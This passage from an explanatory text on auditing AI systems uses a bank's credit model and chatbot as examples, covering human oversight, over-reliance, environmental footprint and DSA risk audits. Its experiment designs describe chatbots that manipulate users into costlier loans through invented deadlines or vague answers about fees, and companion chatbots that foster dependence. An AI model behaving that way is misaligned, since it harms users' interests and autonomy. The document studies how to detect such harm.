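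The auditor can find out whether explanations help officers notice a particular system's errors by giving explanations to half of the officers during the seeded-error test. An explanation that does well in a forward-simulation test, because it helps people predict the model, may still not help them notice when the model is wrong.

### Can oversight rules do harm?

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policies and argued that they make matters worse. Most research suggests that people can't do what the policies expect of them. London police, for example, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. Green argues that the policies still reassure people, so agencies can adopt flawed systems that they would otherwise have had to fix or abandon, and that when something goes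 wrong, the blame falls on a front-line employee with little power over the system.

Green doesn't want to leave decisions to machines. Green's proposed alternative would require an agency to justify a system in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and obtain public approval before using it.

One reply is that the evidence counts only against badly designed oversight. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, agree that oversight fails easily and can create an illusion of control. They propose treating it as a task that an organisation assigns, trains people for and measures by the harm it prevents. They also extend it beyond single decisions to include developers who watch for declining accuracy and compliance officers who can order retraining. Green criticises only judgements on individual decisions, so the two positions are closer than they look.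 Another reply is that oversight has several purposes. *Better together* links it to accountability and empathy as well as to preventing bias, and $d'$ doesn't measure whether an applicant felt heard.

The second step of Green's argument also applies to an audit that checks only for an override button, because a pass would add to the false reassurance. The EDPS checklist similarly advises against deploying a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm.

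When reviewers do badly, the auditor should look for the cause before blaming them. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions for effective oversight, which the EDPS adopts. Overseers need the means to intervene, the relevant information, the freedom to act on their judgement, and intentions that fit the role. Advisers in Poland's employment services lacked that freedom between 2014 and 2019. They could formally change an algorithm's classification of job seekers, but some local managers discouraged or forbade it. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, targets for the number of debt notices led many employees to process them without proper review. At the bank, the auditor would ask how many files an hour the officers must complete, and what happens to an officer whose override turns out badly.

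### Working without the model

Gaube and colleagues distinguish error detection from two other tasks, synergy and handover, which means taking over when the system fails. Officers who have clicked "accept" for three years may have lost the habit of reading a file, so the auditor can test handover by switching the model off for a day in a realistic copy of the system and observing whether the officers keep up.

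Synergy means that people and the system together do better than either alone. To test for it, the auditor uses 5,000 old loans with known outcomes. If the model gets 85% right, officers alone 80% and officers with the model 83%, the model makes the officers more accurate, but together they are less accurate than the model alone. The officers' review might still catch corrupted files, which the old data doesn't include, but the bank couldn't claim that human review makes its lending decisions more accurate.

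### Over-reliance on chatbots

ALTAI includes questions about whether users could come to rely too much on a system, be manipulated by it, or become attached to it. Each of these risks needs its own experiment with users.

An auditor can test for over-reliance by planting errors in a chatbot's answers. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial that did this with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked on six invented cases and could consult a version of ChatGPT that gave either error-free advice or advice containing deliberate errors. About 70% of each group chose to consult it. The group offered the flawed advice reasoned significantly less well, so neither the training nor the freedom to ignore the chatbot fully protected them.

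The bank's auditor could ask volunteers questions about loan terms, some with the chatbot's help and some without. Suppose people answer 60% correctly on their own, 85% when the chatbot is right and 35% when it is wrong. Many of them clearly trust it too much when it errs, but if it is right 95% of the time, they average 82.5% with its help, so relying on it is sensible. It would be more useful to measure whether people check the answers that could cost them a lot of money, which the auditor can do by recording who opens the official table of fees.

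### Manipulation

Good advice and manipulation can both change people's minds. To tell them apart, an auditor can test a chatbot on a choice where one option is clearly better, such as two loans that are identical except that one costs more. Suppose 500 volunteers discuss the loans with the chatbot and another 500 read a neutral information sheet. If 21% of the chatbot group and 12% of the other group choose the more expensive loan, the chatbot has led people to act against their own interests. The difference of 9 percentage points has a margin of error of 4.6 points.

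The auditor then reads the conversations to find out how, for example through invented deadlines or a vague answer about fees. This matters legally because Article 5 of the AI Act bans certain manipulative techniques that seriously distort people's decisions and cause significant harm. A loan choice in an experiment can't establish that all these conditions are met. Manipulation outside the experiment may also involve choices without one right answer, such as whether to borrow at all. For those, the auditor could show volunteers the tactics afterwards and ask whether they still stand by their decision.

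### Emotional attachment

Users may become emotionally attached to a companion chatbot, which is unlikely with a loan chatbot. To measure the companion chatbot's effect, the auditor should randomly assign volunteers to different versions, such as one that says it missed the user and one that doesn't, and follow them for at least several weeks. Comparing heavy users with light users wouldn't show the effect, because lonely people may simply use the chatbot more. Useful measures include a standard loneliness questionnaire before and after, hours of use, and time spent with other people. A final week without the chatbot can reveal dependence.

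Averages may hide the most serious effects. If 18 of 300 people with the affectionate version report severe distress in that last week, compared with 5 of 300 with the other version, the two groups' averages could still be almost the same. People who drop out instead of giving up the chatbot for a week are probably among the most attached, so the auditor has to count them too. Even if the effect is clear, the auditor has to judge whether it is acceptable, because some users gain comfort from such conversations and nobody has defined how much attachment is too much. Auditors need other methods to assess effects on whole populations.

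### The comparison questions for oversight and agency

Auditing oversight, like testing whether explanations are useful, requires human participants, and results vary between groups. In a forward-simulation test, participants predict the model's decision, so the right answer is whatever the model decided, even if it was wrong, whereas an auditor who plants an error for participants to catch knows the right answer independently of the model.

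| | Oversight by reviewers | Over-reliance and manipulation | Emotional attachment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is measured | Share of planted faults caught and of sound recommendations overruled | Acceptance of wrong answers; choices against the user's own interests | Loneliness, use, social contact and distress without the chatbot |
| Ground truth | Yes, for planted faults | Yes, for planted errors and choices with one right answer | None for how much is too much |
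| Unit and threshold | Percentages and $d'$, no agreed threshold | Percentage points, no agreed threshold | Questionnaire scores and hours, no agreed threshold |
| Access | Working screens, files, logs and the reviewers' time | A version with planted errors, and suitable volunteers | Versions that differ in personality, and volunteers for several weeks |
| Ways to sway the result | Warning the reviewers; planting obvious faults; lightening the workload | Choosing expert users; toning down the chatbot for the trial | Running a short trial; leaving out heavy users or dropouts |

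## Environmental well-being

For the environmental half of the societal and environmental well-being requirement, auditors have good physical units but no limits to compare their results with. Electricity use, for example, can be measured in kilowatt-hours, which makes it easier to measure than attachment to a chatbot, but nobody has defined how much of either is too much.

The bank's credit model is small and probably uses little power. Its chatbot runs on a large language model, so an environmental audit should start with the chatbot.

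### From a meter reading to a carbon figure

Suppose the servers behind the chatbot used 1,000 kWh last month. The data centre also needs electricity for cooling and power conversion. Its overhead factor, called power usage effectiveness (PUE), is the building's total consumption divided by that of the computing equipment. Here it is 1.2. If generating each kilowatt-hour releases 0.25 kg of CO2, the chatbot's footprint is

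$$1{,}000\text{ kWh}\times 1.2\times 0.25\text{ kg/kWh}=300\text{ kg}.$$

The auditor checks each of the three numbers separately. The best evidence of energy use is a reading from a meter at the servers' power supply. Without a meter, the bank has to estimate, for example by multiplying 1,400 hours of chip time by the chip's rated power of 0.7 kW, which gives 980 kWh. This estimate can be too high, because chips rarely draw their full rated power, or too low, because the rest of the server also uses electricity. If the chatbot shares its servers with other software, the auditor also needs the logs that show how the bank divided the machine time. The shares of all the software on the servers should add up to the meter's total.

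To calculate the overhead factor, known as power usage effectiveness (PUE), the auditor divides the building's metered energy use by that of the computing equipment over the same period. A low PUE doesn't mean the AI is efficient. If better software cuts the servers' use from 1,000 to 800 kWh and the overhead stays at 200 kWh, PUE worsens from 1.2 to 1.25, even though total consumption falls by a sixth.

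The carbon intensity usually comes from a grid operator or an electricity contract, and this choice can change the emissions estimate more than any error in the meter.

### How the boundary changes the result

The 300 kg covers only servers that were answering customers. Idle servers that the bank keeps ready for busy periods use another 200 kWh a month. Manufacturing the hardware released 3,600 kg of CO2, or 60 kg a month over its five-year life. Fine-tuning the model took 2,400 kWh, which adds 60 kg a month if the bank spreads the emissions over a year.

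| What the bank counts | CO2 per month |
|---|---|
| Active servers | 300 kg |
| Active and idle servers | 360 kg |
| The same, plus manufacture | 420 kg |
| The same, plus fine-tuning | 480 kg |
| All of the above, with a contract for carbon-free electricity | 60 kg |

The last row uses market-based accounting, which credits a company for the clean electricity it buys. Location-based accounting ignores those purchases and uses the average emissions rate of the local grid. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the usual standard for company emissions, accepts both methods, but a bank that reports 60 kg without naming the method hides most of the calculation.

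Calculating emissions from an annual grid average doesn't account for when the servers run. Suppose 70% of the chatbot's electricity use falls in the evening, when the grid emits 0.35 kg per kWh, and the rest at times when it emits 0.15 kg. The weighted average is 0.29 kg per kWh, so the active servers cause 348 kg of emissions, not the 300 kg calculated from the annual average. The annual average would also not show any reduction in emissions if the bank moved its fine-tuning to a sunny afternoon.

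Water use needs a separate calculation. At 1.15 litres per kWh, the average for Google's data centres, the active servers would evaporate 1,150 litres a month. A litre matters much more in a dry region than in a wet one, so the auditor should ask for the location as well as the volume. Power stations and chip factories also use water, which many figures leave out.

### What the AI companies disclose

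*Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed company figure for energy use per prompt. The team, all Google staff, measured the energy used by the machines that serve Gemini, Google's AI assistant, and divided it by the number of prompts. In May 2025 the median text prompt used 0.24 Wh, less than a television uses in nine seconds. The AI chips used 0.14 Wh, the processors and memory around them 0.06 Wh, and idle machines and overhead 0.02 Wh each. When the team counted only the chips in the most efficient tenth of data centres, the figure was 0.10 Wh.

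The French AI company Mistral carried out a life-cycle analysis of its model Mistral Large 2 with the consultancy Carbone 4 and the French environmental agency ADEME. Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) gives the results in CO2 equivalent, which converts other greenhouse gases into the amount of CO2 with the same warming effect. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave a figure for ChatGPT in a June 2025 blog post but did not explain how it was calculated.

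| | Google | Mistral | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Median text prompt | Response of 400 tokens | Average prompt |
| Energy | 0.24 Wh | Not given | 0.34 Wh |
| CO2 equivalent | 0.03 g | 1.14 g | Not given |
| Water | 0.26 mL | 45 mL | 0.3 mL |
| Electricity accounting | Market-based | Location-based | Not given |
| Hardware manufacture | Included in the CO2 figure | Included | Not stated |
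| Outside reviewers | None named | Two consultancies | None named |

Mistral's carbon figure is 38 times Google's, partly because Google's figure accounts for its clean-energy purchases. Google's electricity factor was 94 g per kWh with those purchases and 345 g without them. With the higher factor, a Gemini prompt causes about 0.09 g of emissions, and the ratio falls to 12. The remaining gap may come from longer answers, different hardware or a dirtier local grid. Mistral also had to approximate the impact of manufacturing its chips, because no reliable inventory exists.

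Google's use of the median hides prompts that use a lot of energy. If 90 of 100 prompts take 0.24 Wh and the other ten take 5 Wh each, the median is still 0.24 Wh, but the average is 0.72 Wh. Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a few extreme cases distort the average, which is reasonable for describing a typical user. An auditor estimating Google's total consumption needs the average. Google's reported figure also excludes training.

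Mistral's report doesn't make clear how much of Large 2's footprint comes from training and how much from use. It gives 20,400 tonnes of CO2 equivalent and 281,000 cubic metres of water as the footprint of training the model, but also describes these figures as the impacts "after 18 months of usage".

### Which figures an outsider can check

Anyone can repeat Google's arithmetic. Multiplying 0.24 Wh by 94 g per kWh gives 0.023 g, and adding 0.010 g, mostly for hardware, gives the published 0.03 g. But outsiders can't see the power readings or prompt counts behind those numbers. Mistral's reviewers may have seen comparable data, but the company published no kilowatt-hours, so readers can't apply a different carbon factor. Outsiders can't check any part of Altman's figure.

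Researchers can measure open models on their own hardware, but their results vary widely too. According to Elsworth and colleagues, two methods applied to Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters gave about 1.7 and 0.28 Wh per prompt. Batching is one likely cause of such gaps. A data centre processes many prompts together, whereas the AI Energy Score benchmark keeps models comparable by running one prompt at a time, and this leaves much of the chip unused.

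The lower measurement is close to Google's 0.24 Wh, which makes Google's figure plausible but doesn't confirm it, because the two models differ and nobody outside Google knows how large Gemini is. Estimates of the energy that chip measurements miss agree more closely. Journalists at *MIT Technology Review* doubled the measured energy to account for it, and Google's data imply a factor of about 1.7.

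These company figures are now old for such a fast-moving field. In late October 2026, Adolf (2026), in *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre*, still relied on the numbers from Google and OpenAI. More recent estimates come from outside the companies. The Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard*, launched in September 2026, estimates the energy use of closed models in three steps:

1. Measure open models on known hardware, in more than 2,400 test runs.
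2. Match each closed model to the open models whose observed performance is most similar.
3. Read the closed model's likely energy use off the power curves of those open models.

An outsider can check the first step, since the group publishes its data. The matching is harder to verify, because a company may use special chips or software that make its model run more efficiently than the open models it is matched with. The dashboard also uses the same number of tokens for every model, so it doesn't account for how long-winded a model's answers are.

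Its default settings assume a PUE of 1.45 and electricity from on-site gas generators at 640 g of CO2 per kWh. With these values, 1,000 kWh of computing causes 928 kg of CO2. With Google's PUE of 1.09 and its market-based factor, the same computing causes 102 kg. Users can change both settings, so an auditor should record which ones the bank used.

### What the AI Act asks

Under Article 53 and Annex XI of the AI Act, providers of general-purpose AI models must document the models' known or estimated energy consumption. If they don't know it, they can base the figure on the computing resources they used, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur explains in *Energy and resource efficiency*. This duty applies to the company that developed the chatbot's language model, not to the bank.

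The Green Software Foundation, which promotes its own carbon metric, says the duty omits carbon emissions, hardware manufacturing, a standard method, and public disclosure, since only authorities can see the documentation. The legal analysis *AI, Climate, and Regulation* (2024) finds that the Act also omits the energy a model consumes in use, and proposes an interpretation that would include it. That gap could be large for a popular chatbot, because every conversation uses energy in addition to the energy spent on training.

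Even the narrow duty is in dispute. A voluntary Code of Practice helps providers comply with the Act, but it seems to excuse them in some circumstances when energy data are missing. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, complained to the European Ombudsman that this exemption contradicts the law (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application*). The Commission had told him that it could only judge the Code as a whole. The Ombudsman's office opened an inquiry in February 2026 and closed it on 8 October by encouraging the Commission to fulfil the Act's objectives on energy data (European Ombudsman, 2026, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*).

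A common method for measuring AI's energy use could settle part of this. In 2024 a Commission official said that once a method existed, the Commission could put it into a delegated act, a more detailed supplementary law (Euronews, 2024). The Commission has since consulted on how to measure the energy used in training and running AI, and on a possible energy and emissions label (Digital Watch, *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*).

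Article 40 requires the Commission to request standards on reporting and documentation that improve the "resource performance" of AI systems, for example by reducing the energy that high-risk systems consume over their lifecycle. The request must also cover the energy-efficient development of general-purpose models. The article directs the standards bodies but sets no energy limit for the bank's credit model.

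### European standards so far

CEN-CENELEC's *Environmentally sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (CEN/CLC/TR 18145, 2025) is a 31-page technical report. Technical reports inform readers and contain no requirements, so the bank can't comply with it or violate it.

The draft standard prEN 18287 goes further by setting requirements for evaluating, reporting and communicating an AI system's environmental impact from inception to end of life, according to DIN's *Requirements and guidance for the environmental impact evaluation of artificial intelligence systems* (2026). It applies to both providers and deployers, so the bank could use it for its chatbot. The draft is dated November 2026 and, like most standards for the AI Act, isn't finished. Its published scope includes metrics and ways to reduce the impact, but no maximum impact.

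### How much is too much?

There is no threshold for acceptable emissions partly because a kilogram of CO2 does the same damage whether it comes from a chatbot or a delivery van. No particular level of emissions makes a single AI system dangerous to the climate. Whether 300 kg a month is acceptable depends on how the bank benefits from the system and whether it could get the same benefit with lower emissions.

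An auditor can investigate the second point. Mistral AI reports that environmental impact is roughly proportional to model size, so a model ten times larger has about ten times the footprint for the same amount of text. Suppose the bank's chatbot resolves 90% of enquiries, and a model a tenth of its size resolves 89%. The bank would struggle to justify the larger model on environmental grounds.

The comparison has to use a sensible functional unit, meaning the service for which the auditor counts the energy. Customers want their enquiries resolved, so the unit here should be a resolved enquiry rather than a reply. If a small model takes 0.3 Wh per reply and needs six replies to resolve an enquiry, it uses 1.8 Wh, while a larger model that takes 0.8 Wh per reply and needs two replies uses 1.6 Wh. The bank could set an acceptance criterion of at most 2 Wh per resolved enquiry, based on the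 best alternative it tested.

Limits for data centres may come sooner than limits for AI. The European Commission proposed a rating scheme for data centres in September 2026 and plans a law on minimum performance standards for the second quarter of 2027 (*EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres*, 2026). But a data centre with a top rating can still run a model that is larger than necessary.

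### Efficiency can raise total use

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's coal consumption, because they made steam power worth using in more places. The same could happen with AI. Suppose a new model halves the energy the bank uses per conversation, so the bank expects its monthly consumption to fall from 1,000 kWh to 500 kWh. If cheaper, faster replies lead customers to chat 40% more, consumption falls only to 700 kWh, and the rebound cancels 40% of the expected saving. If the number of conversations triples, consumption rises to 1,500 kWh.

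Google's data are consistent with this argument but don't prove it. Energy per median prompt fell by a factor of 33 between May 2024 and May 2025, while the company's total electricity consumption grew from 2023 to 2024. But the periods differ, the total includes search and video, and AI use might have grown just as fast with less efficient models. To measure a rebound, the auditor has to know how much people would have used the system without the improvement. The bank could find out by giving the new model to a random half of its customers first.

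A report that gives only energy per prompt can show steady progress while total consumption rises, so the auditor should ask for the total as well. Data centres worldwide use about 415 TWh a year, and the European Commission cites projections of 945 TWh by 2030.

### Should the benefits count?

AI can also reduce emissions elsewhere, and an audit that ignores this may fail a system that lowers emissions overall. If the chatbot saves 500 customers a 10 km drive each month, at 0.15 kg of CO2 per km, it avoids 750 kg, more than twice the 300 kg it emits.

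That calculation assumes that all 500 would have driven. If 400 of them would have phoned instead, the chatbot avoids only 150 kg of emissions, which is less than it causes. The bank can't measure avoided trips directly, so it would have to ask customers or compare branch visits with and without the chatbot. It would also have to count indirect harm, which companies have less reason to look for. An AI system that helps find new oil fields may cause far more emissions through the oil than through its servers, and *AI, Climate, and Regulation* criticises the AI Act for failing to address such effects.

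Standards bodies disagree about whether an environmental assessment should cover AI's potential benefits. ISO/IEC's *Environmental sustainability aspects of AI systems* (2025) leaves them out. The draft prEN 18287 includes techniques for evaluating indirect consequences, both positive and negative, and ITU's *Guidelines for assessing the environmental impact of artificial intelligence systems* (2026) add a method for assessing effects on other sectors. The benefits belong in an audit, but on a separate line. If the bank subtracts 750 estimated kilograms from 300 measured ones and reports a footprint of minus 450, the reader can't tell which part was measured.

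### The comparison questions for environmental impact

Explainability has no agreed unit for faithfulness, whereas kilowatt-hours mean the same to everyone. Auditors of energy use argue mainly about what to include.

| | Energy | Carbon and water | Rebound and benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is measured | Electricity used by servers and their overhead | Emissions and water from electricity, cooling and manufacture | Changes in use and in emissions elsewhere |
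| Ground truth | Yes, where meters exist; shared servers need an allocation rule | Partly; depends on emission factors and hardware data | Rarely, since it requires knowing what would have happened otherwise |
| Unit and threshold | Kilowatt-hours, no threshold for AI systems | Kilograms and litres, no threshold for AI systems | The same units, no threshold |
| Access | Meters, machine logs and usage counts | Electricity contracts, locations and supplier data | Usage over time, and ideally a randomised comparison |
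| Ways to sway the result | Leaving out idle machines or training; reporting the median | Choosing a favourable carbon factor or leaving out manufacture | Reporting only energy per prompt; assuming that every benefit is due to the AI |

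## Effects on work, society and democracy

The other half of the societal and environmental well-being requirement covers effects on work, society and democracy, and no part of the Guidelines is harder to audit. An auditor can measure the error rate of the bank's credit model and the electricity its servers use. But to find out whether the model drives refused applicants into expensive debt, the auditor has to follow them after they leave the bank. Such debts can take years to build up, and in the meantime interest rates, rents and other lenders' rules change too. Even a complete record of what happened to these people wouldn't be enough to determine the model's effect, because the auditor would also need to know what would have happened to them without the model, which nobody can observe.

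Dacon (2023), in *Are You Worthy of My Trust?*, suggests that AI's harm to society may be too complex to quantify fully. An auditor can still estimate parts of it by comparing people the system affected with similar people it didn't affect.

### Comparing branches with and without the model

Suppose the bank introduces its credit model in half of its branches, while loan officers in the other half go on deciding alone. Each half receives 10,000 applications a year. A credit agency tells the auditor what share of refused applicants borrowed from a high-cost lender within 12 months:

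| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branches with the model | 12% | 15% | +3 points |
| Other branches | 12% | 13% | +1 point |

A simple before-and-after comparison would blame the model for all 3 points. But the share also rose by 1 point in the branches without the model, so something else, perhaps higher rents, was pushing people towards these lenders. A difference-in-differences estimate subtracts that general change:

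$$(15-12)-(13-12)=2\text{ points}.$$

The estimate depends on the assumption of parallel trends, which here means that without the model, the share would have risen by 1 point in both halves. Nobody can test this directly, but the auditor can check earlier years. If the share was already rising a point a year faster in the branches that later got the model, perhaps because the bank chose branches in poorer districts, that earlier trend accounts for half of the 2 points.

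The rest could be due to chance. If the officers refused 3,400 applicants a year in each half and the model refuses 2,700, the margin of error is about 2.3 points, so the true effect could be zero. The actual margin is larger because a high-cost lender that opens next to one branch affects many of its applicants at once.

The choice of denominator matters even more. Before the change, 12% of 3,400 refused applicants (408 people) went to high-cost lenders. Afterwards, 15% of 2,700 did (405 people). The share rose because the model approved many people whom the officers would have refused, and those it still refused were in greater difficulty. In the other branches, the number going to high-cost lenders rose from 408 to 442. If nobody with an approved loan uses such lenders, the estimated effect across all applicants is a fall of about 0.4 percentage points, so the model seems to have helped.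 The auditor should decide whom to count before seeing the results.

The two halves may also affect each other, for example if people the model refuses apply again at a branch without it. Once every branch has the model, there is no comparison group, and an auditor who arrives then can't make up for that. The bank can prepare for the audit by drawing lots to decide which branches get the model first, which makes parallel trends much more plausible.

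### Yearly audits of the largest platforms

The Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law on online platforms and search engines, comes closest to requiring a real audit of societal effects. Its strictest rules apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires their providers to assess "systemic risks" every year, including harm to elections, civic debate and mental well-being. Providers must also consider how their recommender systems, the AI systems that choose what users see, influence those risks. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks, and Article 37 requires a yearly independent audit at their own expense.

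Most of these services are social networks, marketplaces and search engines. But in August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT to the list as a very large search engine (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*), so the same duties now apply to a chatbot.

For each obligation, the auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments or negative, or explains why no conclusion was possible. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) counts the opinions in the 2025 round:

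| Obligation | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | Unable to conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the risks, Article 34(1) | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Consider how recommender systems and other factors contribute, Article 34(2) | 41% | 36% | 5% | 18% |
| Keep the supporting documents, Article 34(3) | 87% | 9% | 4% | 0% |
| Reduce the risks, Article 35(1) | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

Companies did best on keeping documents, which is the easiest duty to check. Each opinion covers one paragraph of the law, so a single opinion under Article 34(1) covers elections, mental health, illegal products and every other risk together. A reader can't tell from it how well a platform assessed its effect on an election.

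### What the auditors examined

*What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reviews all 19 reports from the first round of DSA audits, in 2024. Auditors mostly checked whether a company had documented a process for assessing risks, whether it had linked each risk to a countermeasure, and whether its paperwork matched the law. Their recommendations also concerned procedure. For example, companies must carry out an extra assessment before they launch a feature likely to have a critical impact on the risks. At least three auditors advised a clearer policy for when to do so, but none of the three concluded that a particular feature should have had such an assessment.

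Google's results were similar in the second round. The accounting firm EY gave the company's five services positive opinions with comments under Articles 34 and 35. According to Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025), EY wanted enough detail on the risk scores for an auditor to reproduce them, clearer wording for three risks, and better tracking of deadlines for countermeasures. Google could make all these changes without finding out whether YouTube worsens users' depression.

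EY used a numerical threshold, which is rare in this field. A control had to work for at least 95% of the period, with an error rate of no more than 5%. But this threshold measures how reliably a procedure runs, so a platform could hold every scheduled meeting about election risks and still recommend fabricated stories about a candidate. Google's *DSA Audit Report* (2025) also makes Google's management responsible for interpreting the law and developing the benchmarks, which means the audited company helps set the standard.

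In *Beyond the Checkbox*, Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) trace this approach to financial auditing. The first-round auditors followed a general assurance standard whose methods include inspecting documents, interviewing managers and repeating a procedure to see whether it works. These methods suit an approval process that works the same way every day, but a recommender system reacts to each user, so its documentation is a poor guide to what a particular 15-year-old will see. Solarova and colleagues examined audits of advertising, recommender transparency and the profiling of minors, but their argument applies at least as strongly to elections and mental health.

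### What they declined to judge

In the first round, auditors gave no opinion on Articles 34 and 35 for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok because the Commission was already investigating them. An industry group that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO had advised auditors to withhold an opinion in many such cases because the Commission might have evidence they hadn't seen. Albert suspects that auditors also feared liability if the Commission later contradicted them. In 2025, investigations again kept auditors from reaching conclusions on several social networks.

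The auditors' reason is weak. An auditor can state the evidence behind an opinion, and a later finding based on other evidence wouldn't make the audit dishonest. The practice also leaves the platforms that worry the regulator most without independent scrutiny.

One firm, FTI Consulting, did give its opinion. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender system, moderation and advertising influenced the risks. X also had a policy of leaving borderline posts online but showing them to fewer people. X counted this only as a safeguard, and FTI objected that it could also be a source of risk. X declined to act on the recommendations, citing the open investigation and uncertainty about what the law requires. It hired BDO for the second round, and BDO gave no conclusion on the obligations under investigation. Companies may change auditors, and other EU rules require rotation, but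 a company that can replace a critical auditor with a more cautious one has a strong influence on the result.

### The 2026 round

Companies began to publish their third set of Digital Services Act risk reports in late 2026. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, point out that the reports still don't address whether companies keep their users safe. Companies did respond to new concerns, however. Google, for instance, added risks from people turning to AI when thinking about suicide and from unhealthy relationships with chatbots.

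The firmest verdict they describe concerns the protection of minors. The pornography site Pornhub refused to verify the age of all its users, arguing that this would drive people to less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. The auditor, FTI, rejected the argument and found the site non-compliant for the second year running. The European Commission had published guidelines on protecting minors in July 2025, and most companies now compare their procedures with them. The guidelines probably make it easier for auditors to judge the substance of those procedures, although in this case the choice of auditor may have mattered just as much.

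### Mental health and the TikTok case

On 6 November 2026 the Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's feed breaches the DSA through its "rabbit hole" effect. The more a user watches videos about sadness, isolation or body image, the more of them the feed recommends. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that TikTok had named some of these risks in its own assessments, but the Commission's investigators concluded that it hadn't analysed them properly. TikTok can contest the finding.

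*Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) shows how weak the evidence in a risk assessment can be. In 2025 TikTok rated its "online engagement risks" as medium-high before safeguards and medium after them. Its main safeguard breaks up runs of similar videos that are harmless individually but may do damage in large numbers. TikTok supported the lower rating with figures on videos it had removed for breaking its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. But the safeguard deals with videos that don't break the rules, so the removal figures don't measure whether a user still gets a fifth sad video in a row. This problem of construct validity could decide the outcome of a risk assessment.

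An auditor could measure the safeguard directly with simulated users, as Solarova and colleagues propose for other duties under the DSA. For example:

1. Create 200 test accounts with the same stated age and country.
2. Have half of them watch every video about sadness to the end, and the other half skip such videos.
3. After two hours, count the share of these videos in each feed and the longest unbroken run.
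4. Repeat the test with the safeguard switched off, which requires the platform's help.

If sad videos make up 30% of the first group's feeds and 4% of the second's, the feed clearly narrows in response to what people watch. If switching off the safeguard raises the first group's share only from 30% to 32%, the safeguard does very little. The test measures only exposure. To find out whether that exposure harms people, the auditor would have to randomly assign real volunteers to feeds with more or less repetition and follow their well-being for weeks, much as in the experiment on attachment to chatbots.

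### Elections and civic debate

Measuring the effect on an election is harder still, because votes are secret and each election happens only once. Solarova and colleagues write that in 2024 TikTok's recommendations, helped by networks of fake accounts, appear to have boosted a once-marginal candidate in Romania. Simulated users could have shown how often the feed recommended that candidate, but not how this affected votes. Comparing districts with many TikTok users to districts with few would not isolate the effect either, because it would partly compare young voters with old ones.

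Critics nevertheless think companies could do much better. The Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties) compared the first two rounds and found "no meaningful evolution" in how platforms describe and address threats to elections and civic debate. Its *From First to Second Iteration* calls for measurable indicators that outsiders can verify. In EDRi's *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments* (2026), the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law doubts that the assessments in their present form will provide meaningful transparency or accountability. The third round adds the EU's voluntary Code of Conduct on Disinformation. According to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, auditors now have to check the commitments of platforms that signed it. This gives auditors something more specific to examine, but a platform could keep its commitments and still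 fail to protect an election.

Google met 331 of 352 obligations in 2025, or 94%, yet all five of its services received a negative overall opinion, because one negative finding is enough. Google rightly objects that this opinion is a poor measure of how well a service complies overall, since a missing translation of one policy can lead to the same verdict as a serious failure to protect users. KPMG, which audits several platforms, sees steady progress, with negative opinions across all obligations down from 11% to 6% in a year. The improvement may mean only that companies have improved their paperwork. KPMG also says that Articles 34 and 35 leave much to interpretation and that auditors need more guidance.

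So far the authorities have offered little help. The European Board for Digital Services (2026), which brings together national regulators, covers only the risk of harm in its yearly overview, not harm that has occurred. The Board declines to call any countermeasure good practice or to assess whether companies comply. It expects stronger evidence in future, partly because the DSA gives researchers a right to request platforms' data.

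### Fundamental rights impact assessments

Article 27 of the AI Act requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. It will therefore apply to the bank's credit model from December 2027, although the DSA doesn't apply to the bank. An ordinary private employer that uses AI to choose whom to hire doesn't have to do this assessment, despite the effect on work.

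The bank has to describe:

- how, how long and how often it will use the system
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect, and how it could harm them
- how people will oversee the system
- what the bank will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain.

The bank must report the results of its assessment to the market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act, and update the assessment when something important changes. It doesn't have to reassess points that its data protection impact assessment already covers.

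A bank must complete the fundamental rights impact assessment required by Article 27 of the EU AI Act before it first uses a system. The assessment can therefore show that the bank considered applicants who might be refused, but not what happened to them. Article 27 sets no maximum level of harm and doesn't require an independent audit of the assessment. The assessment covers specific groups affected by one system, so it will usually omit changes in the whole labour market or in public debate.

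Like the data protection impact assessment, this assessment is more useful to an auditor if it contains a testable prediction. The bank might write that refused applicants could turn to high-cost lenders, and promise to review the model if the number who do rises by more than 10% relative to branches that don't use the model. A year later, the auditor can check whether the bank collected the figures, whether the rise exceeded the limit and, if so, whether anyone reviewed the model.

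### The same kind of tutor, different effects

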